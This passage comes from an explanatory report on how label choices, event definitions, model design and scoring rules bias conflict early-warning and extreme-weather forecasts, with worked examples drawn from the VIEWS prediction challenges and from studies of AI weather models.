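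The researchers then trained models on the same kind of data with different labels. With cost as the label, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when the label was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on a far larger dataset of 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company switched to a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

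A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed. It was a closer proxy, though, and the laboratory results gave the researchers another check.

A humanitarian agency would face much the same problem if it used past aid spending as a label for need. Haas, a data protection researcher at Maastricht University, warns that where data cluster around earlier donor projects, models may associate urgency with past visibility. She offers no measurements, but Obermeyer and colleagues measured the same mechanism, in which people who received less in the past appear to need less now. Arrests have a similar weakness as a label for crime because they also depend on where the police go.

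The repair is harder to apply to early warning systems than the diagnosis, because it relied on the hospital already having a better measure of illness for the same patients. An agency that labels districts by past aid could use household surveys the same way, where they exist, but developers who forecast massacres rarely have a second record that covers every district.

### How definitions change which places look dangerous

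Even when the record is complete and no proxy is involved, someone has to decide what counts as the event. Dutta and colleagues measured how much that choice can matter by scoring one model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three official definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, US hospitals report quality of care under SEP-1, and public health authorities track trends with the Adult Sepsis Event definition.

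| Definition | Visits that count as sepsis | AUROC | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could truthfully report either more than four hours of warning or less than an hour and a half, even though the patients and the scores were identical throughout.

The label's definition also includes a time window. Wong and colleagues found that a high score was followed by sepsis at some point in the hospital stay 13% to 26% of the time, but by sepsis within four hours only 2% to 4% of the time. A conflict model's reported precision likewise means little without the window in which violence had to occur, such as one month or three years.

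In conflict forecasting, the definition of escalation also affects which places rank highest. One possible rule counts any month with at least 25 deaths as an escalation. Another counts any month in which deaths are at least 130% of the district's average over the past year. The four districts below are invented.

| District | Average monthly deaths, past year | Deaths next month | At least 25 deaths? | At least 130% of average? |
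|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 210 | Yes | No |
| B | 40 | 26 | Yes | No |
| C | 10 | 18 | No | Yes |
| D | 0 | 6 | No | Yes, but so would 0 |

The two rules give different results for every district. The fixed cut-off of 25 selects A and B, where heavy fighting was already under way, and labels B as an escalation although deaths there fell by about a third. The relative rule selects C but not A, despite 210 deaths there. It fails in D because 130% of zero is zero, so developers need to add a minimum number of deaths. A minimum of 10 would again exclude the first killings in a peaceful district.

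A relative rule is unaffected by steady under-reporting, which leaves the trend within a district intact. But it is very sensitive to chance in quiet districts. In a district that averages three attacks a month, four attacks are enough to pass the 130% line. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, that will happen in about one month in three, even though the underlying danger hasn't changed. A district that averages 200 attacks would almost never pass the line by chance. A model trained on this label would therefore learn that quiet districts escalate often, when much of that apparent escalation is noise.

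The kind of violence a label counts matters as much as the amount. A model trained only on fighting that involves a state can give a low score to a district where militias are about to massacre villagers, and that score would be correct under the model's label. Users who see a map titled "conflict risk" are unlikely to know that it leaves out such attacks.

Definitions of mass killing combine a death count with a judgement about intent. The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, requires that armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians, targeted as members of a particular group, within a year or less. *"Draining the Sea"* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004), a study of mass killing in guerrilla wars, required at least 50,000 intentional deaths within five years. A campaign that killed 20,000 civilians in two years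 would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one. Both thresholds are absolute numbers, so the murder of 900 people from a community of 5,000 meets neither, while 1,000 deaths in a group of many millions can meet the lower one.

Coders also have to decide whether the killers meant to target civilians. If they readily accept a government's claim that the dead were fighters, they will record its massacres as battles, and the model will underestimate the danger such governments pose to civilians. Language models that sort reports into categories can make the same mistake on a larger scale.

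Developers can avoid some of these problems by forecasting the number of deaths, as Mittermaier and colleagues do, and applying cut-offs afterwards. If the forecast gives a probability for each possible death toll, users can calculate the chance of both "at least 25" and "at least 130% of average", and see which districts rank high under one rule and low under the other. This approach cannot correct errors in the database, such as a massacre listed as a battle.

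## How model design favours continuity and misses new or extreme events

Even with complete data and correct labels, a model can make systematic errors because its design limits the patterns it can learn. In conflict forecasting, these errors mostly involve predicting too little change from the recent past.

### Past violence as the main input

Few inputs to conflict forecasts change fast enough to help predict when violence will occur. Statistics on income or democracy usually describe a whole country for a whole year, so they can't explain why violence broke out in one district in May. Mittermaier and colleagues note that past violence is often the only input with fine local detail and enough change from month to month, which gives it an outsized influence on forecasts. Past violence also reflects unmeasured causes that have already led to killing, such as a local feud.

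Suppose 50 of 1,000 districts had violence last month. Next month, violence continues in 40 of them and breaks out in 10 of the other 950. A rule that raises an alert wherever there was violence last month has a precision of 80%, a recall of 80% and an AUROC of about 0.89. But it misses all 10 new outbreaks. It gives identical scores to the 950 districts that were peaceful last month, so its AUROC among them is 0.5, no better than chance.

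*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) focuses on outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful countries. These are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from, and the base rate is so low that even a strong warning sign can leave the estimated risk low. In the invented districts, a peaceful district has a risk of about 1%. A sign that made an outbreak ten times as likely would raise the risk to about 10%, but the district would still rank below every district with recent violence in a list of all 1,000.

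Mueller and Rauh turned to newspapers for inputs that change faster. They used a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to appear together, to reduce more than four million articles to a mix of topics. They then fed the topics into a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Questions about topics mostly came after questions about past conflict, so the same change in coverage could matter much more in a peaceful country than in one at war. Several topics were linked to a lower risk of conflict, and these became more important for predicting outbreaks in peaceful countries. A decline in some kinds of ordinary news may therefore be a warning sign.

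In an earlier paper, *Reading Between the Lines* (2018), Mueller and Rauh compared each country's news with its own usual coverage. If stories about the army always fill 20% of one country's news, that share does little to help predict when war might start. A rise from 2% to 6% in another country could be informative, even though 6% is still the lower share. Such changes within countries predicted the timing of conflict well and were especially useful when risk rose in previously peaceful countries. But news text has some of the same gaps as news-based event data.

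### What grid cells and monthly totals hide

Developers also have to decide how finely to divide time and space. Suppose 2, 4, 8 and 16 people die in successive weeks in one district, and 16, 8, 4 and 2 in another. Deaths are doubling every week in the first district and halving in the second, but a model that receives only monthly totals gets the same number, 30, for both.

Combining data over large areas hides local change in the same way. If monthly deaths in an old war zone fall from 400 to 340 while deaths in a previously calm province rise from 0 to 40, the national total falls from 400 to 380. A country-level model would treat the new conflict as part of an overall fall in deaths.

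Smaller cells make the new conflict easier to see, but they also make violence much rarer in the data. Mittermaier and colleagues divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 cells. In an average month of their training data, fewer than 0.4% of cells had recorded deaths from fighting involving a state. By contrast, up to 41 of the 80 countries had at least one such death in a single test year.

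With so few violent cases to learn from, the models tended to spread risk around existing conflicts. Most of their false alarms were in clusters of cells near active fighting, where only some cells went on to have deaths. They were better at predicting where people would die than when, and their forecasts rarely followed the spikes in actual deaths. The researchers also divided the area into six regions and gave each its own model, which could in principle adapt to local patterns of conflict. Those models had fewer violent cases each and did slightly worse than a single model for the whole area.

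### Forecasts that stop at the highest past value

A decision tree groups past cases by their features and bases its forecast for a new case on the group it falls into. If the group containing the largest past sieges has four cases, with 5, 10, 30 and 75 deaths, an ordinary tree forecasts the average, 30, for any new case in that group. A siege ten times larger than any in the training data would fall into the same group, so the tree would still forecast 30 deaths. Averaging hundreds of trees doesn't help, because none of them can forecast more deaths than the worst case it learned from.

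Mittermaier and colleagues forecast a range of possible death tolls rather than a single number, but this only partly removes the limit on how high a forecast can go. Two of their three methods reuse past tolls as the possible outcomes, so they give zero probability to any toll above the highest one in training. The third fits a smooth curve with a long upper tail, which leaves some chance of an unprecedented toll. Automated selection chose this method for 75% of the models that covered the whole area. But decision trees still set the curve's centre and width, which stop changing once an input passes the range in the training data.

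Removing the ceiling on forecasts can be worse. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) lists the results of 16 entries in a competition run by the ViEWS team. Three entries that fitted smooth curves to the inputs had average error scores of more than 1.5 million, while a forecast of zero deaths everywhere scored 57. The paper does not explain these failures, but the likely cause is that the curves kept rising steeply beyond the range of the data.

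### The small gain over a place's own history

Mittermaier and colleagues compared their tree models with forecasts based only on past deaths to measure how much the models added. One benchmark treated the death tolls from a grid cell's last 12 months as equally likely outcomes for each month of the coming year. Another added the tolls from the eight surrounding cells, and a third used the cell's tolls from the last 20 years. The tree models also used geography, natural resources, population, climate, vegetation and some economic data.

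The main score measures how far the forecast range lies from the actual toll, averaged over all cells and months. Lower is better.

| Year | Tree model, whole area | Best history benchmark | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.940 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 1.138 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 0.224 |

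The tree model scored better every year, by an average of 0.007. Its advantage was about 10% in 2018 but less than half a percent in 2021 and 2022, when a few extreme death tolls dominated the scores. The additional inputs and more elaborate model hardly helped with those extremes.

Because nearly all cells have no deaths, even a useful improvement barely changes the average score. Mittermaier and colleagues used simulated data to estimate how much better forecasts would have to be to produce a gain of 0.007. They started with near-perfect forecasts and moved some forecasts of violence to the wrong cells or months. Each additional 10% of misplaced forecasts worsened the score by 0.018 to 0.027, so the gain corresponds to placing roughly three or four more violent cases in every hundred correctly. That number would be higher if the forecast death tolls were also inaccurate. The simulation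 shows that the gain could matter, but the six wins in a row are better evidence that it was not luck. The model also ranked first among the grid-level entries in a live test from July 2024 to June 2025.

The tree model's design works against continuity in one way, by always giving every cell a small chance of violence, even in a country with no recorded deaths. When the researchers ranked it against the five benchmarks country by country, it came fifth on the main score, because benchmarks that forecast exactly zero scored slightly better where there was no violence. It came first when they counted only countries that had violence that year. But a small chance is still a weak warning. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the model gave more than a 99% chance of no deaths in a period when a significant number of people died.

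Relying too heavily on continuity can also exaggerate danger. A benchmark that forecast roughly the last known toll for every month of the following year scored 9.75 in 2023, more than 40 times worse than always forecasting zero. It carried forward some very high tolls from late 2022 that did not recur in 2023.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a useful comparison because it has abundant data. AI weather models learn from a reconstruction that gives global weather conditions several times a day since 1979. If they still underestimate extremes, a general shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers can also compare them with physics-based models, which use equations of motion to calculate how the atmosphere will change.

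*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on every case in 2020 in which a place on land exceeded its 1979–2017 record for that month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave could produce many heat records at neighbouring grid points.

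Across all temperatures in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi were more accurate than HRES, the leading physics-based model, at most lead times. For record-breaking temperatures alone, HRES was more accurate than all three AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast record heat as too cool and record cold as too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compared this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They attributed it to the models interpolating between past weather patterns without any built-in physics.

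Zhang later co-wrote a study that complicates this explanation. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted correct forecasts, misses and false alarms for 2022. For heat records, with forecasts from one to ten days ahead combined, the results were:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Records forecast for every 100 that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
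| HRES (physics) | 53% | 35% | 152 |
| GraphCast | 30% | 50% | 60 |
| Aurora | 27% | 71% | 38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18% | 50% | 37 |

HRES correctly forecast the most records, but about two thirds of the heat records it forecast never happened. It generally ranked first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record occurred, because that method ignores false alarms. When they used a score that penalised false alarms more heavily than misses, HRES did much worse than the AI models at longer lead times. The models' forecasts contained similar amounts of useful information about extremes, and most of the difference in their scores came from how readily each model forecast a record.

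Training can explain much of that difference. These AI models were trained to minimise an average error, usually the squared error, which favours forecasts in the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39°C, which is below the record even though the chance of breaking it is 50%. HRES simulates one possible future, so it might forecast either 36°C or 42°C. If researchers examine only the days that reached 42°C, the 39°C forecast looks three degrees too cool, although it was the best average. The error would also look larger on days that broke the record by more.

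Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by adjusting how readily each model forecast a record. HRES still caught more records than GraphCast at the same precision. They expected newer AI models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble, because those models learn from the same history.

For heat, later tests mostly contradict that expectation. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every simulation in the physics ensemble. The figure was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. A standard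 statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9% to 16%, so this fault could be fixed without AI. But the corrected ensemble forecast too many records, and the AI models gave more accurate probabilities.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles and found a less even improvement. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records, by 18% to 34% for heat. For wind records, one of them was 29% worse. The gains in heat forecasts also came partly from avoiding false alarms. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain at the record threshold came from cases without a record. When heat records did occur, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics ensemble's by a measure of the whole forecast range. For the most extreme cold, by contrast, all four AI models forecast the events themselves better than the physics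 ensemble did.

These results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the training objective. The newer models differ from the older ones in both, and often in their training data and starting conditions as well. None of these four studies trained the same architecture on the same data with two different objectives, which would be the direct test. The success with heat does show that neural networks have no general inability to forecast beyond local records. A local record may also be less new to a model than it seems, because a model trained on the whole world may have seen similar weather elsewhere.

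A district's first massacre may likewise resemble earlier massacres in other places, which is a reason to train conflict models on many countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, since climate models can produce realistic heatwaves that never happened. This is harder to do for conflict, because researchers have no equally trustworthy simulator of civil war.

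### Models that agree on the past

Two models can also fit past data equally well but disagree about a new case. Suppose food prices and protests rose together in every past outbreak. One model relies on prices and the other on protests. They make identical forecasts for every past case, so no test on past data can show which is better. If prices then soar in a country where the government has banned protests, the first model raises an alert and the second doesn't.

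Van Velthoven and colleagues found something similar in their AI ensembles, though the models differed. All four had beaten the physics ensemble on heat records. The study also looked at temperatures that exceeded the old record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation in that month's maximum. Two days ahead, two of the models forecast more than twice as many of these events as occurred, and the other two forecast only about two thirds as many. The evidence is thin because there were only 28 such cases, each a single grid cell at one time, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave.

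Developers can run several models and treat disagreement as a sign that a case is unfamiliar. Agreement is a weaker sign that a prediction is right, because models can all be wrong about the same events. Zhang and colleagues found that AI weather models tended to share errors in this way, possibly because the models had learned from the same data.

### When continuity is the best forecast

Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, defend simple models that forecast violence from recent violence. They argue that these models often give the most reliable forecasts, and that there are also theoretical reasons to use them, because conflict data are sparse and conflict keeps changing.

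Only two of the 16 competition entries listed by Randahl and Vegelius beat all four simple benchmarks on all three scores. One was their own model, which builds continuity into its structure. It sorts each country-month into peace, escalation, war or de-escalation, according to whether anyone died that month and the month before. A country at peace can only stay at peace or move to escalation, so it can't enter the war state without a month of escalation first. These restrictions leave the model with less to learn from scarce data and make its forecasts more stable.

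But an accurate forecast can be of little use as a warning. In the example of 1,000 districts, the rule based on last month's violence raises 50 alerts, all for places where officials already know about the fighting. If analysts also expect peaceful places to stay peaceful, as they often do, nobody will warn of the ten new outbreaks.

Suppose a second model raises the same 50 alerts and adds 60 in peaceful districts, five of which are correct. Precision falls from 80% to 41%, and overall accuracy falls from 98% to 93%. The second model is worse on both measures, but it is the only one that warns of any new outbreak. If an agency sent mediators to all 60 districts and they prevented violence in one of every three places where it would otherwise have broken out, the agency would pay for 36 missions for each outbreak prevented. That would be worthwhile if an outbreak did more harm than 36 missions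 cost. An agency that only needs to know where to send next month's food convoys in existing war zones would do better with the first model.

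## Loss functions, scoring rules and alert thresholds

Two models with the same form and the same training data can make opposite mistakes if their developers define error differently. Training adjusts a model to minimize its loss function, a formula for its error on past cases. Evaluators then use a similar formula, called a scoring rule, to compare finished forecasts, and a threshold determines which forecasts trigger an alert. At each step someone decides, often without noticing, how bad a missed massacre is compared with a false alarm.

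### A single number for a small risk of a massacre

Suppose a district has a 99% chance of no deaths next month and a 1% chance of 120. If a model has to forecast a single number f, its expected squared error is

0.99 × f² + 0.01 × (120 − f)²

This is smallest at f = 1.2, the mean. The expected absolute error, for any f from 0 to 120, is

0.99 × f + 0.01 × (120 − f) = 1.2 + 0.98 × f

Expected absolute error is smallest at f = 0, the median. A forecast of 1.2 deaths suggests a minor incident and a forecast of 0 looks like an all-clear, so neither shows that 120 deaths are possible.

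Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) use this district in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* to argue against single-number forecasts. They compare it with a place that has a 60% chance of one death and say both have a mean of 1.2. The second mean is actually 0.6, but their point holds if the example is changed to a 60% chance of two deaths. Minimising squared error then produces the same forecast for both places, although a massacre is possible in only one. Minimising absolute error is worse, because it produces a forecast of 2 where two people may die and 0 where 120 may die.

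Developers often train models on the logarithm of deaths so that a few huge wars do not dominate. They first add one to each count, because zero has no logarithm. In the example, log(121) is about 4.8, and 1% of that is 0.048, which converts back to a forecast of roughly 0.05 deaths instead of 1.2. Training on raw counts has the opposite drawback, since a single error of 1,000 deaths in a major war adds as much squared error as a hundred errors of 100 deaths elsewhere.

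### The first VIEWS competition

The VIEWS team has run two public forecasting competitions, and in the first, the choice of score nearly decided the result. Entrants forecast deaths in Africa from fighting that involves a state, by country or by grid cell. They had to predict the change in deaths:

change = log(deaths in the target month + 1) − log(deaths in the last known month + 1)

On a scale that takes the natural log of deaths plus one, a rise from 0 to 120 deaths is a change of 4.8, and a rise from 1,000 to 1,120 is a change of 0.11. One task for entrants was to forecast October 2020 to March 2021 in advance. Six months contain few outbreaks, so entrants also forecast every month from 2017 to 2019, two to seven months ahead.

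Hegre and colleagues report that most models scored worse on common measures than a rule that always forecast no change. In most countries deaths stay at zero from month to month, so the no-change rule is exactly right most of the time. A model trained on squared error forecasts a small average change in many of those countries, so it is slightly wrong in each of them. However, the rule's success depended heavily on the measure.

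It did best on a score that the VIEWS team had designed for the competition, called TADDA (targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation). The team wanted to penalise forecasts of a fall before a rise, or the reverse, more than errors of the same size in the right direction. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, give the formula:

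TADDA = distance between forecast and outcome + penalty

The penalty applies only when the forecast and the outcome lie on opposite sides of a band from −0.048 to +0.048, or about a 5% change in either direction. It equals the distance from the forecast to the edge of the band.

Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that the change will be +0.3, or about a third more deaths, and otherwise expects −0.3. If she forecasts +0.3, her score is 0 when she is right and 0.6 + 0.252 = 0.852 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.34. If she forecasts no change, her score is always 0.30, which is better because lower scores are better. Under plain absolute error, forecasting +0.3 would be better, with an average of 0.24 against 0.30 for no change. Her best forecast under TADDA is +0.048, the edge of the band, until she is two-thirds sure of a rise. TADDA was supposed to encourage forecasters to get the direction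 right, but it rewards them for hiding a view about the direction unless they hold it strongly.

Bracher and colleagues then tested this on real data. They treated a country's last nine monthly death tolls as equally likely outcomes and drew two single-number forecasts from them, one that minimised squared error and one that minimised TADDA. These are the average scores by country for 2017–2019:

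| Forecast | Squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Last nine months, best for squared error | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Last nine months, best for TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| VIEWS ensemble | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

The VIEWS ensemble, which combines several models, came first on squared error and last on TADDA. The no-change rule came last on squared error, by a wide margin, and second on TADDA. The first two rows are based on the same beliefs about the future, so they differ only because of the choice of score.

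The independent scoring committee relied mainly on squared error, which the organisers had announced in advance. It objected that no model could beat the no-change rule on TADDA. None of the entries did, but the table shows that a very simple forecast designed for TADDA could. Bracher and colleagues conclude that organisers should either announce one score beforehand or specify which feature of the forecast they want, such as the mean or median, and then use a score that fits it.

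### The 2023/24 challenge and its scores

The organisers asked for probability distributions instead of single numbers in the next round, which the German foreign ministry funded. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which runs VIEWS with Uppsala University, wanted decision-makers to learn of "low yet alarming risks" as well as the most likely outcome. Entrants submitted up to 1,000 simulated death tolls for each place and month. A forecast with 10 tolls of 120 and 990 of 0 would express the risk in the invented district, a 1% chance of 120 deaths.

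Thirteen teams submitted 24 contributions by June 2024. They forecast July 2024 to June 2025 using data that ended in April 2024, and also forecast 2018 to 2023 as a larger test. The forecasts covered countries worldwide and grid cells in Africa and the Middle East. Some entries reused each country's past death tolls. Others used random forests, searched history for sequences of deaths with a similar shape, or applied transformers, the architecture behind language models.

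The organisers also dropped logarithms because they expected raw counts to reward models for predicting values above zero. This matters because 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-cell months have no recorded deaths.

Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible toll x, a forecast implies a probability F(x) that deaths will be x or fewer. A perfect forecast would have F(x) equal to 0 for every x below the true toll and 1 for every x at or above it. The CRPS squares the difference between the actual and perfect F(x) at each x and adds up the squares. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

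In the invented district, the gap in a quiet month is 0.01 for each of the 120 values from 0 to 119, so the CRPS is 120 × 0.01² = 0.012. In the month of the massacre, the gap is 0.99 for each value, so the CRPS is 120 × 0.99² = 117.6. The CRPS is a proper score, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

There were two secondary scores. The log score depends on the probability that the forecast gave to what happened:

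log score = −log₂(probability of the outcome's bin)

The organisers sorted tolls into 11 bins, such as 0, 1–2, 3–5 and 101–250. A forecast that assigned zero probability to the bin that occurred would receive an infinite penalty, so they added one imaginary draw to each bin.

The interval score uses the range that is supposed to contain the true toll 90% of the time, with a 5% chance that the toll is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. The score is the width of the range, plus 20 times the distance from the true toll to the nearest end of the range if the toll falls outside it.

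The totals below show which forecasts these scores favor when most cases are zero. They cover 100 months in the invented district, with one massacre of 120 people, and compare three forecasters who each repeat the same forecast every month. Lower totals are better.

| Monthly forecast | CRPS | Log score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly no deaths | 120 | 11.4 | 2,400 |
| 1% chance of 120 deaths | 118.8 | 9.4 | 2,400 |
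| 10% chance of 120 deaths | 216 | 19.8 | 12,000 |

A forecaster who states the true 1% risk of a massacre scores only 1% better on the CRPS than one who rules it out. The advantage is about 18% on the log score. It disappears on the interval score, because a 1% risk lies outside the 90% range and both forecasters get a range of 0 to 0 deaths. Including a catastrophe with a chance below 5% makes no difference to this score unless the forecast also includes other deaths.

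The same thing happened with real data. One benchmark drew its forecasts from 20 years of death tolls, and Mittermaier and colleagues found that at most 1.9% of its draws were above zero. It got the same interval scores as a forecast of zero deaths everywhere.

All three scores penalize a forecaster who overstates the risk tenfold. On the CRPS, anyone who stated more than a 2% chance would score worse than someone who ruled the massacre out. This is fair if the aim is accurate probabilities, but the scores don't account for whether a missed massacre matters more than a false alarm.

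The log score also does not measure how far a forecast was from the actual toll, so a forecaster who put the 1% on 90 deaths would get no credit if 120 people died, because 90 is in a lower bin. The CRPS measures distance between tolls but not between places. If a model gives a 100% probability to ten deaths in one grid cell and they happen in the next one, it scores 10 for the false alarm and 10 for the miss, while a forecast of zero everywhere would score only 10 in total. An earlier draft, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), listed nearness in time and space among the qualities of a good forecast, but none of the three scores rewarded it across cells or months.

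The CRPS also gives most of its weight to the largest wars. Across the six test years at grid level, Mittermaier and colleagues found that the average CRPS closely tracked total deaths, with a correlation above 0.999 for their own model. The log score instead tracked the number of cells with any deaths (correlation 0.98). The log score is therefore more useful to developers who want to detect small new conflicts, and the CRPS to those who care about total deaths.

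Details of the calculation can matter too. Hegre and colleagues give a benchmark based on the last 12 months a log score of 0.08 to 0.10 at grid level, while Mittermaier and colleagues give the same benchmark about 0.86. The imaginary draws probably explain the difference. Adding eleven draws hardly affects a forecast with 1,000, but if a forecast has only 12 draws, all zero, it lowers the probability of no deaths to 13 in 23. Mittermaier and colleagues' model beats the benchmark on either calculation, though by far less on the organisers' figures.

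### Who won

At country level, different scores had different winners in the 2018–2023 test years. These are some of the results that Randahl and Vegelius list:

| Forecast | CRPS | Log score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder | 44.9 | 0.68 | 807 |
| Observed Markov model | 45.9 | 0.58 | 868 |
| ConflictForecast | 47.5 | 0.62 | 770 |
| Muchlinski and Thornhill | 48.3 | 1.71 | 937 |
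| Country's last 12 months | 49.4 | 0.65 | 874 |
| Always zero | 56.8 | 1.59 | 1,137 |

ShapeFinder, which finds similar past sequences and averages what followed them, had the best CRPS but a worse log score than the simple 12-month history. Randahl and Vegelius's own Markov model had the best log score, and ConflictForecast, which adds news topics to conflict history, had the best interval score.

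Muchlinski and Thornhill's entry beat that historical benchmark on the CRPS, but on the log score it did worse than forecasting zero everywhere. Their test forecasts were single numbers, and the organisers used a Poisson distribution to generate the spread around them. A Poisson forecast centred on 100 deaths puts almost all its probability between about 70 and 130, which is much too narrow for a war. The organisers had warned entrants that this method probably understated uncertainty. The poor log score may therefore be due more to the added spread than to the model.

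Scoring whole distributions also made the always-zero forecast look worse. Mittermaier and colleagues' main model beat that forecast on the CRPS in all six test years. When they reduced each distribution to its single most likely toll and used absolute error, the model lost to the always-zero forecast in three of those years. Reducing the distributions to one number discarded much of the model's useful information about the risk of violence.

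By their own account, Mittermaier and colleagues ranked first at grid level in the VIEWS team's evaluation of the live year, but the ranking doesn't show how large their lead was. Randahl and Vegelius's comparison ends in 2023, so it cannot show which country-level model did best on the live outcomes. The organisers planned to score the live year against UCDP's provisional monthly data, because the final data would not yet exist. A model could therefore lose points for correctly forecasting deaths that UCDP recorded only later.

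A few wars probably dominated the live country scores as well. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which describes another forecasting model, reports 57,166 deaths in Ukraine from August 2024 to July 2025, more than three times the figure for any other country. It reports 10,506 in Sudan. A model that was off by 10% in Ukraine would add about as much absolute error as one that missed just over half of the deaths in Sudan. The paper's count appears to be broader than the challenge's, since it includes 10,029 deaths in Mexico, where most of the violence is between criminal groups, but this hardly affects the comparison between Ukraine and Sudan.

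### From a probability to an alert

However good the distribution, an agency still has to decide whether to raise an alert. Let p be the probability of violence, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the agency warns, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it stays silent, its expected cost is p × C(miss). It should warn when silence is more expensive:

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

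Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss carries a loss of 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Among cases just above that threshold, about 19 in 20 alerts will be false, but the agency will still be right to issue them. With equal losses, the threshold would be 50%. For the district with a 1% risk, the agency should warn only if the loss from a miss is more than 99 times the loss from a false alarm.

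In practice, a response costs R whether or not violence was coming, and prevents harm worth B if it was. The agency should then act when p is greater than R/B. With R = 1 and B = 20, the threshold is again 5%. If the response works only one time in three, B drops to about 6.7 and the threshold rises to 15%. An agency with ineffective mediators should therefore require a higher probability of violence before sending them out, however severe the violence would be.

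Many agencies have a fixed budget, so their alert threshold varies. If officials can act on only ten countries, the threshold is the risk of the tenth-ranked country. The same 20% risk could put a country on the list in a calm year but not in a violent one.

The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. Where only one attack in five is recorded, a model may estimate a risk of 5% when the true risk is about 25%. A threshold set at 5% would then trigger an alert only when the true risk reached about 25%.

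### Reweighting rare events

Developers can also build the cost of a miss into training. When only 1 case in 100 is an event, a model can achieve a low average loss while learning little about events. A common remedy is to multiply the loss on each event by a weight w, so that mistakes on events count for more. If the true risk is p, the probability that minimises the weighted log loss is

stated risk = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

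With p = 1% and w = 99, the stated risk is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.99), or 50%. Out of 100 cases, the one event counts as much as the 99 peaceful cases together, so the model learns as if half of all cases were events. Keeping only one in every 99 peaceful cases would have the same effect.

Developers who know the weight can undo the distortion afterwards:

true risk = stated risk / [stated risk + w × (1 − stated risk)]

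This turns 50% back into 1%. A model never fits perfectly, so developers may prefer to adjust its outputs to match observed frequencies. Fritz, Dworschak and Mehrl's entry to the 2023/24 challenge did this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the model's scores to the outcomes.

An agency that applied its 5% threshold to the uncorrected weighted output would raise alerts at true risks as low as about 1 in 1,900. To alert at a true risk of 5%, it would need a threshold of 84% on the weighted scale.

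Some common tests cannot detect inflated probabilities, because the weighting formula preserves the order of cases. A district with a 2% risk still ranks above one with a 1% risk, even though the model now gives them 67% and 50%. AUROC depends only on that order, as does the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. Mittermaier and colleagues used the latter to tune the part of their model that predicts whether anyone will die. They still had a safeguard, because the resulting probability set the share of simulated death tolls above zero, and inflating it would have worsened the CRPS of the finished forecast.

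The weight also implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A model with a weight of 99 and an alert threshold of 50% warns when the true risk reaches 1%, as it would if someone had decided that a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers often choose 99 only because it balances the data. In a calmer region with one event in every 1,000 cases, the same routine would give a weight of 999, and missing an identical massacre would count as about ten times worse only because massacres had been rarer there.

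### Who sets the costs and who bears the errors

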